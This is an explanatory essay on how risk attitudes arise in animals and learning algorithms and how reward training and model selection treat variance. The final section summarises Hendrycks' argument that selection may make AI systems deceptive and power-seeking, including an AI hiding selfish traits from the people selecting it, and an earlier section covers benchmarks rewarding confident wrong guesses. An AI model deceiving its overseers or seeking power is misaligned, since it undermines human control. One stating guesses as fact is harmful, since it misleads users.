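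Most of them also assume that the dominant knows exactly how well the subordinate could do elsewhere. *Cooperative breeding and the selection for information sharing among groupmates* (Olivier, Fawcett and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption, because a subordinate probably knows its own quality better than the dominant does.

### Skew as a response to scarce food

In *Risk-sensitive foraging and the evolution of cooperative breeding and reproductive skew*, Poethke and Liebig (2008) start with the food supply and ask when a group would benefit from having skew. This differs from the popular argument about risk, which starts with skew and is about its effect on animals' choices.

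In their model, an animal cannot breed unless it has at least an amount s of food. Beyond this threshold, its expected number of offspring is

F(x) = M × (x − s)² / [(x − s)² + h²],

where x is its food for the season, M is the most offspring it can have, and h is the amount of food beyond the threshold that brings half of M. If h is very small, the curve is almost a step. If h is large, each additional offspring needs a lot more food. Animals search for food separately, and then either keep what they find, pool it and share it equally, or pool it and give it all to one breeder.

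A simplified version with two animals shows why the best arrangement depends on the food supply. Each animal finds either 6 units of food every season or, with equal chances, 2 or 10 units. An animal with enough food raises one brood, and any extra food is wasted. The table gives the average number of broods per animal, including the one that does not breed.

| Food needed to breed | Food each animal finds | Each keeps its own | Equal shares | All to one breeder |
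|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2 or 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 or 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

When breeding takes little food, equal sharing protects both animals against a bad season. When breeding takes a lot of food and the supply is scarce but steady, neither animal can breed alone or on an equal share, so a brood is possible only if one of them gets everything. Poethke and Liebig conclude that one of these two kinds of group always does better than living alone. The last row shows that this does not hold for every distribution of food.

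With normally distributed food, as in their main model, the advantage of skew also shrinks as the food supply becomes more variable. Suppose animals find 1 unit of food on average and need 1.5 to breed, and that the curve is a step. If the standard deviation is 0.5, about 16% of solitary animals can breed, and a pair with a single breeder raises 2.4 times as many young per head as solitary animals do. If the standard deviation is 0.2, fewer than 1% of solitary animals can breed, and the pair raises about 77 times as many per head.

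A higher average does not mean that the helper benefits. If c is an animal's chance of becoming the breeder and r is its relatedness to its partner, it should join when the pair's output per head, divided by a solitary animal's, is greater than

(1 + r) / (2[c + r(1 − c)]).

A sister who will never breed needs a ratio of 1.5, so she should join in either of the two cases above. A half-sister with no chance of breeding (r = 0.25) needs a ratio of 2.5 and should join only when the food is steadier. An unrelated animal with a 10% chance of becoming the breeder needs a ratio of 5, and one with no chance should never join.

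In this model, skew arises because food is scarce and breeding takes a lot of it, and skew can favour caution. In the table, where breeding takes 10 units, a solitary animal should prefer the variable food, which lets it breed half the time instead of never. A pair with one breeder should prefer the steady food, which lets it breed every season instead of three seasons in four. Selection would therefore favour pairs that avoid variable food, although a biologist who knew only that half of the adults had no young might expect them to take risks.

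Some field observations fit the model. Pied kingfishers generally breed without helpers at Lake Naivasha in Kenya, but depend on them at Lake Victoria, where the fish are smaller and farther away and the birds catch them less often. Among carnivores, reproduction tends to be more demanding in species with high skew. Neither comparison tests the model directly, because the lakes and the species differ in many other ways.

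The link between skew and steady food is less certain. In *Eusociality outcompetes egalitarian and solitary strategies when resources are limited*, Fronhofer, Liebig and colleagues (2018) extended the model so that animals competed for a limited food supply and groups could feed every member enough to survive before giving the surplus to one breeder. Groups with a single breeder then also did well where food was highly variable. Sharing food reduced the risk of starvation, and giving the surplus to one animal still made breeding possible.

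### Waiting to inherit

A helper with no young of its own may still have a high residual reproductive value if it is likely to take over the group. In the hover wasp *Liostenogaster flavolineata*, which lives in colonies of two to ten females, only one female lays eggs at a time. When she dies, the oldest of the others replaces her, an arrangement biologists call a *social queue*.

Foraging away from the nest is dangerous, so wasps near the front of the queue should do less of it. Suppose a breeder can expect ten offspring, and the first in line has a 50% chance of becoming a breeder while a wasp further back has a 10% chance. Their residual reproductive values are then five and one. If the benefit of a foraging trip to a helper's relatives is worth 0.1 of her own offspring, the first in line should accept up to a 2% chance of dying on the trip, and the other wasp up to 10%.

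*Molecular signatures of alternative reproductive strategies in a facultatively social hover wasp*, by Catherine Bridge, Jeremy Field and colleagues, fits this prediction. It reports that older, higher-ranking helpers forage less than younger ones, which suggests that they avoid dangerous work as their chances of breeding improve. Asset protection usually predicts that older animals will take more risks, but older helpers in this queue to breed have more to lose. Physical decline could also make older wasps forage less, so isolating the effect of rank requires comparing wasps of the same age.

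Inheritance may also explain why some animals join groups of strangers. Many subordinates in the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* are unrelated to the dominant female and lay almost none of the eggs, although they live for only one breeding season. *Unrelated Helpers in a Primitively Eusocial Wasp* notes that dominants often die, which gives subordinates a real chance of taking over. It is harder to explain why an unrelated subordinate feeds the dominant's young when she could just wait to take over.

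### Skew and social learning

Animals can also make their food supply steadier by copying others. In *Reproductive skew affects social information use*, simulated foragers either explored or learned from others where to find food. Explorers more often found very rich or very poor patches. Copiers seldom ended up in a poor patch, because other animals tend to remember only the better ones, but they also seldom had a rich patch to themselves. Copying evolved more readily in populations with low skew, and it was most useful when food was unevenly distributed and stayed in the same places for a while.

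When males and females in the simulations differed in skew, they could evolve different ways of learning. They became more specialised if they shared the same environment, with one sex coming close to pure exploration and the other to pure copying. In a study of starlings, birds that relied more on information from others had a less variable food intake, which supports one part of the model but does not show that skew caused the difference.

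The simulations varied skew by changing how much energy an animal needed to breed. As in Poethke and Liebig's model, skew is high when breeding takes a lot of energy, but here each forager has to get that energy from its own food, so the more variable strategy can be better. Whether a high energy requirement favours exploring or copying may therefore depend on whether the animals pool the food they find.

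## How perception and learning produce attitudes to risk

The theories so far explain an animal's attitude to risk by its effect on survival or reproduction. But an animal can also come to avoid or seek variable food because of how it remembers and learns, even if selection never acted on that preference. Kacelnik and Bateson's 1996 review gives reason to suspect this. Animals mostly avoided variable amounts of food or were indifferent to them, but they almost always preferred variable delays before food arrived.

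### Why hunger does not explain both preferences

The energy budget rule cannot easily explain this difference. Both kinds of variation make a bird's reserves at dusk less predictable, so under the rule a bird should either avoid both or seek both. Houston and Rosenström reject the claim that the rule predicts nothing about delays. In a 1987 model by John McNamara and Houston, the best response to variable delays depends on the animal's reserves and the time it has left to feed. Animals in very different states should therefore respond differently, yet nearly all the animals tested preferred variable delays.

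Another possible explanation for a preference for variable delays is that animals calculate the rate of food supply for each visit separately, then average those rates. Suppose one source gives three seeds after 10 seconds, and another gives three seeds after either 2 or 18 seconds, with equal chances. Over many visits, both supply 0.3 seeds per second of waiting. But an animal that averages the rates calculates 1.5 seeds per second for the variable source's short visits and 0.17 for its long ones, an average of 0.83, so it would prefer that source.

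Bateson calls this average the short-term rate. An animal that chooses by this rate should be indifferent between the variable source and a fixed delay of 3.6 seconds, the harmonic mean of 2 and 18 (the reciprocal of the average of their reciprocals). Bateson and Kacelnik adjusted a fixed delay until starlings had no preference, and the resulting delay did not differ significantly from the harmonic mean of the variable delays.

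The short-term rate predicts responses to variable amounts less well. Variation in amount should matter only if larger meals take longer to eat, so Bateson and colleagues expected rufous hummingbirds to avoid flowers with variable volumes of nectar and prefer flowers with variable sugar concentrations. The twelve wild birds they tested were indifferent to variable volumes and avoided variable concentrations.

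### How blurred memories create a preference

*Scalar utility theory* tries to explain both preferences by the way animals remember quantities. It builds on Weber's law, according to which the smallest difference that an animal can notice between two stimuli is proportional to their size. The theory assumes that memory has the same kind of error. If the true amount or delay is μ, the remembered value follows a normal distribution with

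mean μ and standard deviation γμ,

where γ (gamma) is constant for a given animal and task. At γ = 0.4, which is an estimate for starlings, memories of a 3-unit meal have a standard deviation of 1.2 units and memories of a 7-unit meal have one of 2.8.

An animal that receives 3 or 7 units with equal probability therefore has a skewed memory of that option. Its memories of the small meal form a narrow peak, and its memories of the large meal spread into a long upper tail. The average remembered value is still 5, but half the values are below 4.2. To choose between options, the animal draws one value at random from its memory of each and takes the option with the larger amount or the shorter delay. Since more than half the values for the variable option are below average, the animal tends to reject that option when it wants a large amount and choose it when it wants a short delay.

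The table shows how often this happens at γ = 0.4 in two choices that Bateson and Kacelnik (1995) gave starlings in *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources*.

| Variable option | Fixed option | Better outcome beats fixed option | Worse outcome beats fixed option | Animal chooses variable option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or 7 units of food | 5 units | 72% | 20% | 46% |
| Delay of 2.5 or 60.5 seconds | 20 seconds | 99% | 6% | 52% |

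The theory predicts no preference when the fixed option equals the geometric mean of the two variable outcomes. This mean is √(3 × 7), or about 4.6 units, for the amounts and √(2.5 × 60.5), or about 12.3 seconds, for the delays. A fixed amount of 5 units is slightly more than 4.6, so the animal should tend to choose it. A fixed delay of 20 seconds is longer than 12.3, so the animal should tend to choose the variable delay, even though it averages 31.5 seconds.

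In Bateson and Kacelnik's experiment, six starlings pecked at lit keys to earn crumbs. Before each free choice, the birds completed eight trials that each offered only one option, so they experienced both options equally often. All six strongly preferred a variable delay before food to a fixed one. When the amount of food varied instead, they showed no clear preference in their choices, but all six took longer to start a trial that offered the variable amount (29 seconds on average, against 17 for the fixed amount). They also pecked slightly less while waiting for it.

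The result for amounts is compatible with the theory, because even the 108 choices that each bird made in a final session are too few to distinguish 46% from 50%. The result for delays is in the predicted direction but much stronger than predicted. The birds chose the variable delay almost every time, whereas the theory predicts that they would choose it at most 54% of the time for any γ between 0.16 and 0.6, the range of published estimates.

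The starlings' pecking supports another assumption of the theory, that animals remember the separate delays. During the long delays, they pecked quickly at around 2.5 seconds, almost stopped, and started again as 60.5 seconds approached. Their behaviour was also compatible with the short-term rate. Bateson and Kacelnik had tried to make this rate equal for all the options, but the birds changed it by hesitating longer before some trials than others.

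The theory's simple prediction also depends on the two outcomes being equally likely. If three delays in four last 60.5 seconds and the fourth lasts 2.5 seconds, the average is 46 seconds. A bird with an accurate memory would judge a fixed delay of 46 seconds to be shorter about three times in four, and should avoid the variable option. When two amounts are equally likely, the theory always predicts risk aversion, so it cannot account for the rats, macaques and apes that preferred an even gamble to a fixed amount equal to its average.

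A related explanation assumes that animals perceive amounts on a logarithmic scale. *Irrational risk aversion in an ant* (2021) compares a feeder that always has 5 seeds with one that has 1 or 9. Five seeds seem five times as good as one, but nine seem less than twice as good as five. Houston and Rosenström object that this leads to risk aversion only if the animal averages its perceptions of the separate meals, which such accounts assume without justification.

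### How learners give up on variable options

Even a learner with a perfect memory can become risk-averse if its early results determine which options it keeps trying. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, call this the *hot stove effect*, after the proverbial cat that sits on a hot stove and then avoids cooler ones too. The learner keeps choosing options it overestimates, so further results correct those estimates, but it stops choosing options it underestimates and never discovers the mistake.

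Suppose one option always yields 5 and another yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. A large number of learners know what the fixed option yields. Each tries the variable option and keeps choosing it as long as its average so far is at least 5. Half of them get 0 on the first try, conclude that the option is worthless and never return. The others get 10 and continue, but many leave later when bad luck brings their average below 5. The share of learners still choosing the variable option is 25% after 10 rounds, 8% after 100 and 2.5% after 1,000. All the learners that left undervalue the option, although it yields as much on average as the fixed one.

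In this example the learners lose nothing by abandoning the variable option. But if it yielded 0 or 12, for an average of 6, half of them would still abandon it after one try and get 5 from then on.

This bias can arise even if a learner does not abandon an option completely. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, gives the example of an animal that searches for one type of plant because it seems richer in energy, but sometimes comes across another type on the way. The animal still learns about the second type, but more slowly.

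Denrell calculates the bias for payoffs that are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected overall average after ten more observations is 1/6. If they average −1, the expected overall average after one more is −2/3. Across all learners, the final estimate averages −0.141 instead of zero, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative estimate. With a standard deviation of five, the average estimate is −0.705, so the bias is larger for options with more variable payoffs.

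The problem partly remains even for learners that allow correctly for the amount of evidence. Denrell shows that Bayesian learners, which combine their observations with accurate prior expectations, are right on average. But if payoffs and expectations are normally distributed and learners take more samples when early results are good, most learners finish with estimates below the average of their prior expectations. A minority with large overestimates balances them out.

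The bias against risky and new options shrinks as learners gather more observations. Denrell and March also find that it is weaker when learners adapt slowly or imprecisely, because they are slower to drop an option after a bad start. But such learners also stay longer with options that really are bad. Denrell and March argue that competitive selection has the same bias because it too reproduces whatever has succeeded so far.

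The hot stove effect explains choices in the wild better than it explains those in many laboratory experiments. In Bateson and Kacelnik's experiment, most trials gave starlings no choice, so the birds kept sampling the option they liked less. Learning can still affect preferences in such experiments if animals give more weight to recent results, but the direction of the effect depends on the order of the rewards. As Houston and Rosenström point out, an animal that gets a run of trials with no reward followed by a run with large rewards may come to prefer the variable option, while the same results in the opposite order would deter it.

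### Risk aversion in artificial bees

In an experiment by the biologist Leslie Real, bumblebees chose between blue flowers, which each held 2 microlitres of nectar, and yellow flowers, a third of which held 6 microlitres while the rest were empty. Both colours averaged 2 microlitres, but the bees made about 85% of their visits to the blue flowers. One explanation is that each extra drop of nectar is worth less to a bee than the last. Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002), in *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, showed that bees could behave this way even if every drop had the same value.

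Each simulated bee made 100 landings in a field of blue and yellow flowers. A small neural network controlled each bee's flight, and 28 genes specified the network's starting state and how it learned from nectar. In each generation, 100 bees foraged separately, and a bee's chance of becoming a parent depended on the average amount of nectar it had collected. Offspring inherited the genes but not what their parents had learned.

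Flowers of one colour always supplied 0.7 microlitres of nectar. A fifth of the flowers of the other colour supplied 1 microlitre and the rest supplied none, for an average of 0.2. The better colour was random in each generation and changed at some point during each bee's life, so a bee could do well only by learning quickly. Bees that learned from their rewards evolved within 500 generations in five of the ten runs.

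Niv and colleagues then tested these bees with two colours that gave the same average reward. One always supplied 0.5 microlitres, and the other supplied 1 microlitre half the time. The bees consistently preferred the constant colour.

However, the constant colour had also been the richer one while the bees evolved, so they might have inherited a preference for constant flowers. To rule this out, Niv and colleagues evolved new populations with two constant colours, one supplying 0.8 microlitres and the other 0.3. The ancestors of these bees had never encountered a colour with variable rewards, so selection could not have acted on the response to one. The new bees still preferred the constant colour in the same test.

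The preference came from how quickly the bees learned. In simplified form, a bee updates its estimate of a colour after each visit by the rule

new estimate = old estimate + η × (nectar received − old estimate),

where η (eta) is the learning rate. The evolved rate was about 0.8, so the latest visit counted for far more than all earlier ones. After an empty flower, a bee's estimate of the variable colour is at most 0.2 microlitres, and after a full one it is at least 0.8. The constant colour stays at 0.5.

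Suppose a bee picks the colour with the higher estimate nine times in ten and the other colour once in ten. After an empty flower, it takes ten visits on average to return to the variable colour, and after a full flower it takes about 1.1. The two results are equally common, so the bee makes two visits to the variable colour in every 11.1, or about 18%. This bee avoids variable flowers because it spends much longer acting on a bad result than on a good one.

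Niv and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions about how bees choose, any learning rate above zero makes a bee visit the variable colour less than half the time. The higher the rate, the less often it visits that colour. The proof covers only choices in which one option is constant, although simulated bees were also risk-averse when both colours varied. The result implies that real bees that learn faster should be more risk-averse, which can be tested.

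Buchkremer and Reinhold (2010), in *The emergence of variance-sensitivity with successful decision rules*, report that simple rules for choosing food can produce preferences for constant amounts and for variable delays. Because these rules maximise long-term food intake, selection for efficient foraging could in principle produce both preferences, which Kacelnik and Bateson found in their review.

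### What a preference reveals about past selection

Finding that a species avoids variable food is therefore only weak evidence that selection favoured caution. The artificial bees became risk-averse even though their fitness depended on their average nectar intake, with no threshold to reach and no extra penalty for a bad run. Likewise, a strong preference for variable delays does not show that an animal's ancestors gained by taking risks.

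Selection can still influence a preference that begins as a side effect of learning. If variable flowers were often the better choice, bees that gave up on them too soon would collect less nectar, and selection might favour slower learning or more exploration. But where the options have similar averages, as in most experiments on risk, a learner loses little or nothing by preferring the steady one, so selection would do little to remove the preference.

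Experiments can help to distinguish risk aversion caused by learning from risk aversion caused by a concave fitness function. If an animal avoids a variable option because it stopped sampling it, the aversion should weaken when the experimenter makes it try both options equally often. If the cause is a concave fitness function, the aversion should persist, and it should change with the animal's needs, for example when it is close to starving. Neither test is conclusive, because imprecise memories could also produce an aversion that persists despite equal sampling, and hunger might change how an animal learns.

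Machines can acquire attitudes to risk in the same way. When Niv and colleagues used the evolved learning rules to control a small wheeled robot, the robot also preferred the constant colour. Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, studied epsilon-greedy, a widely used algorithm that usually chooses the option with the best average so far but occasionally picks one at random. When options have the same average payoff, the probability that the algorithm chooses the less variable option approaches 1 under a wide range of conditions. For a time, it can even prefer that option when the more variable one pays more on average.

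The random choices do not prevent this, because they are too rare to correct a low estimate quickly. Haupt and Narayanan describe two changes that make the algorithm risk-neutral. One weights each result according to how likely the algorithm was to choose that option, which compensates for the options it seldom tries. The other gives the algorithm optimistic estimates of options it has little data on. Neither change alters the payoffs, so knowing what the algorithm is rewarded for is not enough to predict its attitude to risk. The same may be true of language models trained on rewards.

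## How training and selection of AI systems treat variance

A language model is a program that responds to text with text. Developers first fit it to a huge body of writing, then usually refine it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number called the *reward*, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make well-rewarded attempts more likely. Developers also choose among finished models, some run evolutionary searches over programs, and users adopt some products and drop others. Reinforcement learning and these three other processes all select AI behaviour, but they treat variance differently.

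| Process | What varies | What carries over | How score turns into selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward training | Attempts by one model | The model's internal settings, which change slightly after each batch | A straight line in the basic form, a curve in others |
| Choosing the best trained version | Models from separate training runs | The top version | Winner takes all |
| Evolutionary search | Programs that differ by mutation or recombination | Copies of high-scoring programs | Whatever rule the designer sets, such as a cut-off |
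| Adoption by users | Products on the market | Popular products, and the features that rivals copy | Depends on what users reward and punish |

Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model and releases only the best. One training method produces models that score 60 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and another produces an average of 59 with a standard deviation of 5. The best of ten averages about 61.5 with the first method and 66.7 with the second. The developer therefore gains from variation between versions, but the released version does not necessarily take risks when it answers a question.

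A model also gains little from such gambles on a long test. On 1,000 questions, a model that always earns 0.6 of a mark scores exactly 60%. A model with a 60% chance of a full mark on each question also averages 60%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 percentage points. The luckiest of ten such models would score about 62.4%, less than a steady model that scored 63%.

Evolutionary search is closer to selection among animals, because separate programs compete and their copies inherit their behaviour. If a designer keeps the top tenth after one noisy test, a rare type of program with a 30% chance of passing the cut-off triples its share each generation, however poor its average score. The same rule governed truncation selection in Kolodny and Stern's simulations. Testing each program many times and averaging the results removes most of this advantage. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich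 point out in *The Selfish Machine* that people also still decide which of the resulting programs to launch, modify or abandon.

### Training on average reward

The standard aim of reinforcement learning is to maximise the average reward over all the attempts a model might make. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RSPO*, call this aim risk-neutral. In its basic form, the algorithm adjusts the model after each attempt by

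(reward − average reward) × the direction that makes the attempt more likely.

Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of question cautiously, for a sure reward of 0.6, or boldly, for a 40% chance of 1 and otherwise nothing. A bold success pushes the model towards boldness more strongly than any cautious answer pushes it towards caution. But bold answers fail more often than they succeed, and over thousands of attempts the net push depends on the difference between the average rewards, 0.6 and 0.4, so the model becomes more cautious. If bold answers succeeded 60% of the time, the pushes would cancel. Variance makes individual adjustments noisier without changing their average direction, much as individual luck averages out in a large population. With few attempts or large adjustments, chance can still decide which way the model shifts.

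Some popular algorithms depart from the straight line. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) generates several attempts at each problem and divides each attempt's advantage over the group average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, worked out what this maximises when every answer is simply right or wrong. If s is the model's chance of solving a problem, GRPO in effect maximises

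2 arcsin(√s)

instead of s itself. This result assumes a very large number of attempts per problem and leaves out some safeguards that the full algorithm uses to keep each adjustment small.

The curve flattens until s reaches one half and then steepens. For two hard problems, GRPO therefore favors a 25% chance of success on each over 0% on one and 50% on the other. For two easier problems, it favors 50% on one and 100% on the other over 75% on each. This affects how success rates are spread across problems, but it gives the model no incentive to gamble within a single problem, because attempts marked only right or wrong can differ only in their chance of success.

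### Why right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing

A model that is risk-neutral in reward can still look reckless to its users, because the reward may not reflect how much a mistake harms them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

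Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth uses a graded scale, on which "I don't know" may still score lower than a passable answer containing falsehoods. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, and a developer who chooses between versions by these scores will choose the one that guesses.

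Human ratings can add to the problem. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained to predict these ratings pick up the same preference.

Even a very risk-averse test-taker should guess on such a test, because a wrong answer scores the same as an abstention, so guessing is no evidence of a taste for variance. For the user, however, a wrong answer may be worse than none. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 to the user, a wrong one −3 and an abstention 0. A guess with a 30% chance of being right then scores 0.3 points on average on the test, but its average value to the user is 0.3 − 2.1, or −1.8. The test gives −3 and 0 the same score and gives credit only above zero, so the score is a convex function of the user's benefit. The guesser is protected from losses, as is the man in Rubin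 and Paul's model whose income is already too low to attract a mate.

Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A model should then answer only when

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0, or p > t.

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. They want established benchmarks to adopt this rule, because adding a few tests for false statements would have little effect while so many others reward guessing. Some school examinations have long used such penalties.

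The algebra shows which answer scores best. It explains more about actual models the more heavily developers rely on such tests to train and select them.

### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Many uses of AI need only one good result. A programmer can generate ten solutions, run them all through automatic tests and keep one that passes. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *max@k* is the average reward of the best of k attempts. These scores can reverse the ranking of the cautious and bold answers.

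| Number of attempts | Best reward, always cautious | Average best reward, always bold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 0.60 | 0.98 |

The probability that all four bold attempts fail is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so the average best reward is 0.87. With nine attempts, even an answer with a 10% chance of a full reward has a higher average best reward than the cautious one.

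Max@k favours variance because an attempt adds value only if its reward, x, exceeds M, the best reward among the other attempts. It then adds x − M. The added value is therefore zero up to M and rises linearly after that, which makes it a convex function of x whatever the value of M. If three other attempts have rewards drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the fourth adds x⁴/4 on average. An even chance of 0.25 or 0.75 then adds about 2.6 times as much on average as a sure 0.5.

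Pass@k needs more care, although Zhang and colleagues call it risk-seeking too. As Thrampoulidis and colleagues show, a model that solves a problem with probability s has a pass@k of

1 − (1 − s)^k,

which is a concave function of s. A higher success rate on a problem raises the score for every k, so pass@k changes what the model should do only when progress on one problem costs success on another. Suppose one model always solves the first of two problems and never the second, while another solves each 40% of the time. The first model averages 50% on single attempts and the second only 40%, but with four attempts the scores are 50% and 87%. Pass@k thus favours spreading ability evenly across problems, even though the results of individual attempts become less reliable.

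The slope of the curve, k(1 − s)^(k−1), determines how much weight training gives to each problem. With ten attempts, a problem the model solves 1% of the time gets about nine times its usual weight. A problem it solves half the time gets about a fiftieth of its usual weight, since ten attempts will almost always include a success.

### Experiments with risk-seeking training

Ordinary training can make a model more reliable while reducing the variety of its attempts. In *The Best of N Worlds*, Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a programming model with GRPO, rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. On a set of contest problems, the success rate for single attempts rose from 21.1% to 25.7%, but the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts fell from 54.1% to 51.6%. The trained model concentrated its probability on fewer answers, and some correct solutions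 that it had occasionally produced became almost unreachable.

The simplest way to train for max@k is to generate a group of k attempts and credit each with the reward of the best. A poor attempt then gets as much credit as an excellent one in the same group, a problem that Zhang and colleagues call "hitchhiking". Over enough groups the undeserved credit cancels out, but it slows learning. Their method, Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization (RSPO), instead credits each attempt with the amount it adds to the expected best reward.

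They tested RSPO on five sets of mathematics problems, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). The simple method got worse as k rose from 2 to 8. RSPO beat it throughout and tended to work best when training and testing used the same k. On one set of competition problems, for example, ordinary training did best when the model had a single attempt, and training with k = 8 did best when it had eight. The pattern also held for a larger model and for two sets of problems written after the original model was released, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain it.

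Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, used a formula that moves smoothly from the average reward towards the maximum:

(1/β) × log E[e^(βr)],

where r is the reward and E the average over attempts. This is the certainty equivalent of a gamble for a decision-maker with exponential utility. When β (beta) is close to zero, it equals the average, so the bold answer is worth 0.40. It is worth 0.63 at β = 2, which already beats the cautious 0.6, and 0.89 at β = 8. A negative β makes the model risk-averse, and at −2 the bold answer is worth only 0.21.

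In a demonstration with 100 options, the best option gave a reward of 1.0, but almost all of the learner's initial choices were at or near another option that gave 0.6. The learner stayed there when β was below 4 and found the best option when β was 4 or more, though very large values slowed learning. It succeeded because the formula gave great weight to the few times it tried something better by chance. A preference for options with variable rewards can't explain this, since every option's reward was fixed.

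Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models for mathematics. Compared with GRPO, their method raised pass@32 by about four percentage points on average and kept single-attempt accuracy about the same or slightly higher. However, it was less reliable on easy problems. More problems went from always solved with GRPO to unreliably solved with the new method than the other way around. With a very large number of attempts, two of the models also still did worse than they had before any reinforcement learning.

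Bagirov and colleagues found more modest gains from training for max@k. On simple Python problems, their method raised the average best reward in 128 attempts to 0.710, compared with 0.673 for the next best method and 0.619 before training. On the contest problems, it reached 0.718, compared with 0.710 before training, and four competing methods scored below the starting model. When they rewarded only programs that passed every test, ordinary training cut single-attempt success from 21.1% to 9.2%. A strict threshold may favour gambles in theory, but it gives little guidance to a learner that rarely meets it.

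All these experiments used models with at most eight billion parameters and trained them on mathematics and programming. They show that developers can change how a model trades average quality against variety on those tasks. None tested whether the trained models also became more willing to gamble with money or safety.

### Attempts that share one policy

The k attempts in a max@k group all come from one *policy*, the model's set of probabilities for its possible responses, and contribute to one shared result. The group resembles a winner-take-all contest in that the best attempt wins, except that rival animals each gain only from their own wins.

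This difference can reverse which option selection favors. In Dekel and Scotchmer's example of pairs of rivals, a sure payoff of 1 beat a gamble that paid 2.5 a third of the time and 0.25 otherwise. Under max@2 the gamble is better, because the best of two attempts averages 1.5. The size of the prize also matters under max@k, whereas a narrow win is enough against a rival. If the gamble paid 1.01 a third of the time and nothing otherwise, it would take 12 attempts for the best result to average more than 1.

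Some caution also helps when attempts share a result. With four attempts, the best plan is to make three bold ones and one cautious one. The average best reward is then 0.91, compared with 0.87 for four bold attempts, because the cautious attempt still earns 0.6 if the others fail. A model that generates its attempts independently cannot guarantee this mix, but it can average 0.88 by answering boldly about 84% of the time. By contrast, four rival males facing the same choice would all evolve to gamble, because a lone cautious male would win only when the three others failed. That would happen 22% of the time, which is less than his equal share of 25%.

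Repeated gambles average out over an animal's life, but not under max@k, which counts only the best of k attempts. A user who keeps the best of a hundred attempts discards the failures, so variance becomes more valuable as the number of attempts grows.

When a gamble on an unusual method solves a problem, reward training makes that method more likely in future, much as offspring inherit a parent's lucky birth rate in Heller and Robson's model. This can reduce the variety of methods that made the discovery possible, as the results for 128 attempts suggest.

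### Copies that share a fate

Copies of one model have the same internal settings, so they have the same flaws. Suppose a million copies each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure in a year, for an average of a hundred failures a year. If the failures are independent, about a hundred copies will fail every year. If they all stem from one flaw that an unusual event could trigger, no copies will fail in most years, but very rarely the whole million will fail together.

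Ordinary reward training cannot distinguish these cases, because it scores each attempt separately. If one investment has a slightly higher average return than another, training on average reward teaches a model to recommend it to everyone who asks. Each recommendation may be reasonable, but if the investment fails, all the users lose at once. When animals fully share their luck, selection would favour dividing effort between options, as in Frank's example of the forager with two ways of getting food. A developer who wanted a model to spread its recommendations in the same way would have to score the combined result of many answers.

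Shared fate also matters when developers decide which models to continue. Suppose use of a bold line of models grows by 20% with each release, but each release has a 5% chance of causing a scandal that ends the line. Use of a cautious line grows by 10% with no such risk. The bold line has higher average growth, 14%, but a 64% chance of ending within twenty releases. With five independent bold lines, there is an 89% chance that at least one survives twenty releases. Use of a surviving bold line would have grown 38-fold, compared with about sevenfold for the cautious line.

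Whether caution prevails may therefore depend on how many independent lines compete. Real lines are probably not fully independent, since Boudry and Friederich note that AI companies borrow heavily from one another. Several products could therefore share a flaw, and a feature can remain in use after the model that introduced it is gone.

### Natural selection or domestication

In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and is likely to make them selfish. He relied on three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, some leave more copies than others, and the copies resemble their originals. AI systems meet all three because developers make many different systems, some spread more widely than others, and later systems keep some of their features. Hendrycks expected competition to lead companies and governments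 to adopt the most effective agents and give them more and more autonomy. He thought these agents would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints. He called a trait selfish if it expands an AI's influence at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates this argument.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reply that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many docile breeds by not breeding aggressive dogs. They argue that what matters is whether selection is blind and who controls reproduction. People decided what to build and release after GPT-4, which did not produce its successor by copying itself and competing in the wild. Competition between companies need not favour dangerous products either. Airlines have become much safer in a competitive market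 with strict regulation, partly because passengers avoid airlines with poor safety records.

They consider the objection that an AI might understand how people select it and hide its selfish traits. They answer that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so the objection does not explain how selection made it selfish. This is a fair reply to an argument about gradual evolution but, as they acknowledge, it offers little reassurance about an AI that became deceptive in some other way. They also stress that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", since an army could breed AI systems for their ability to kill.

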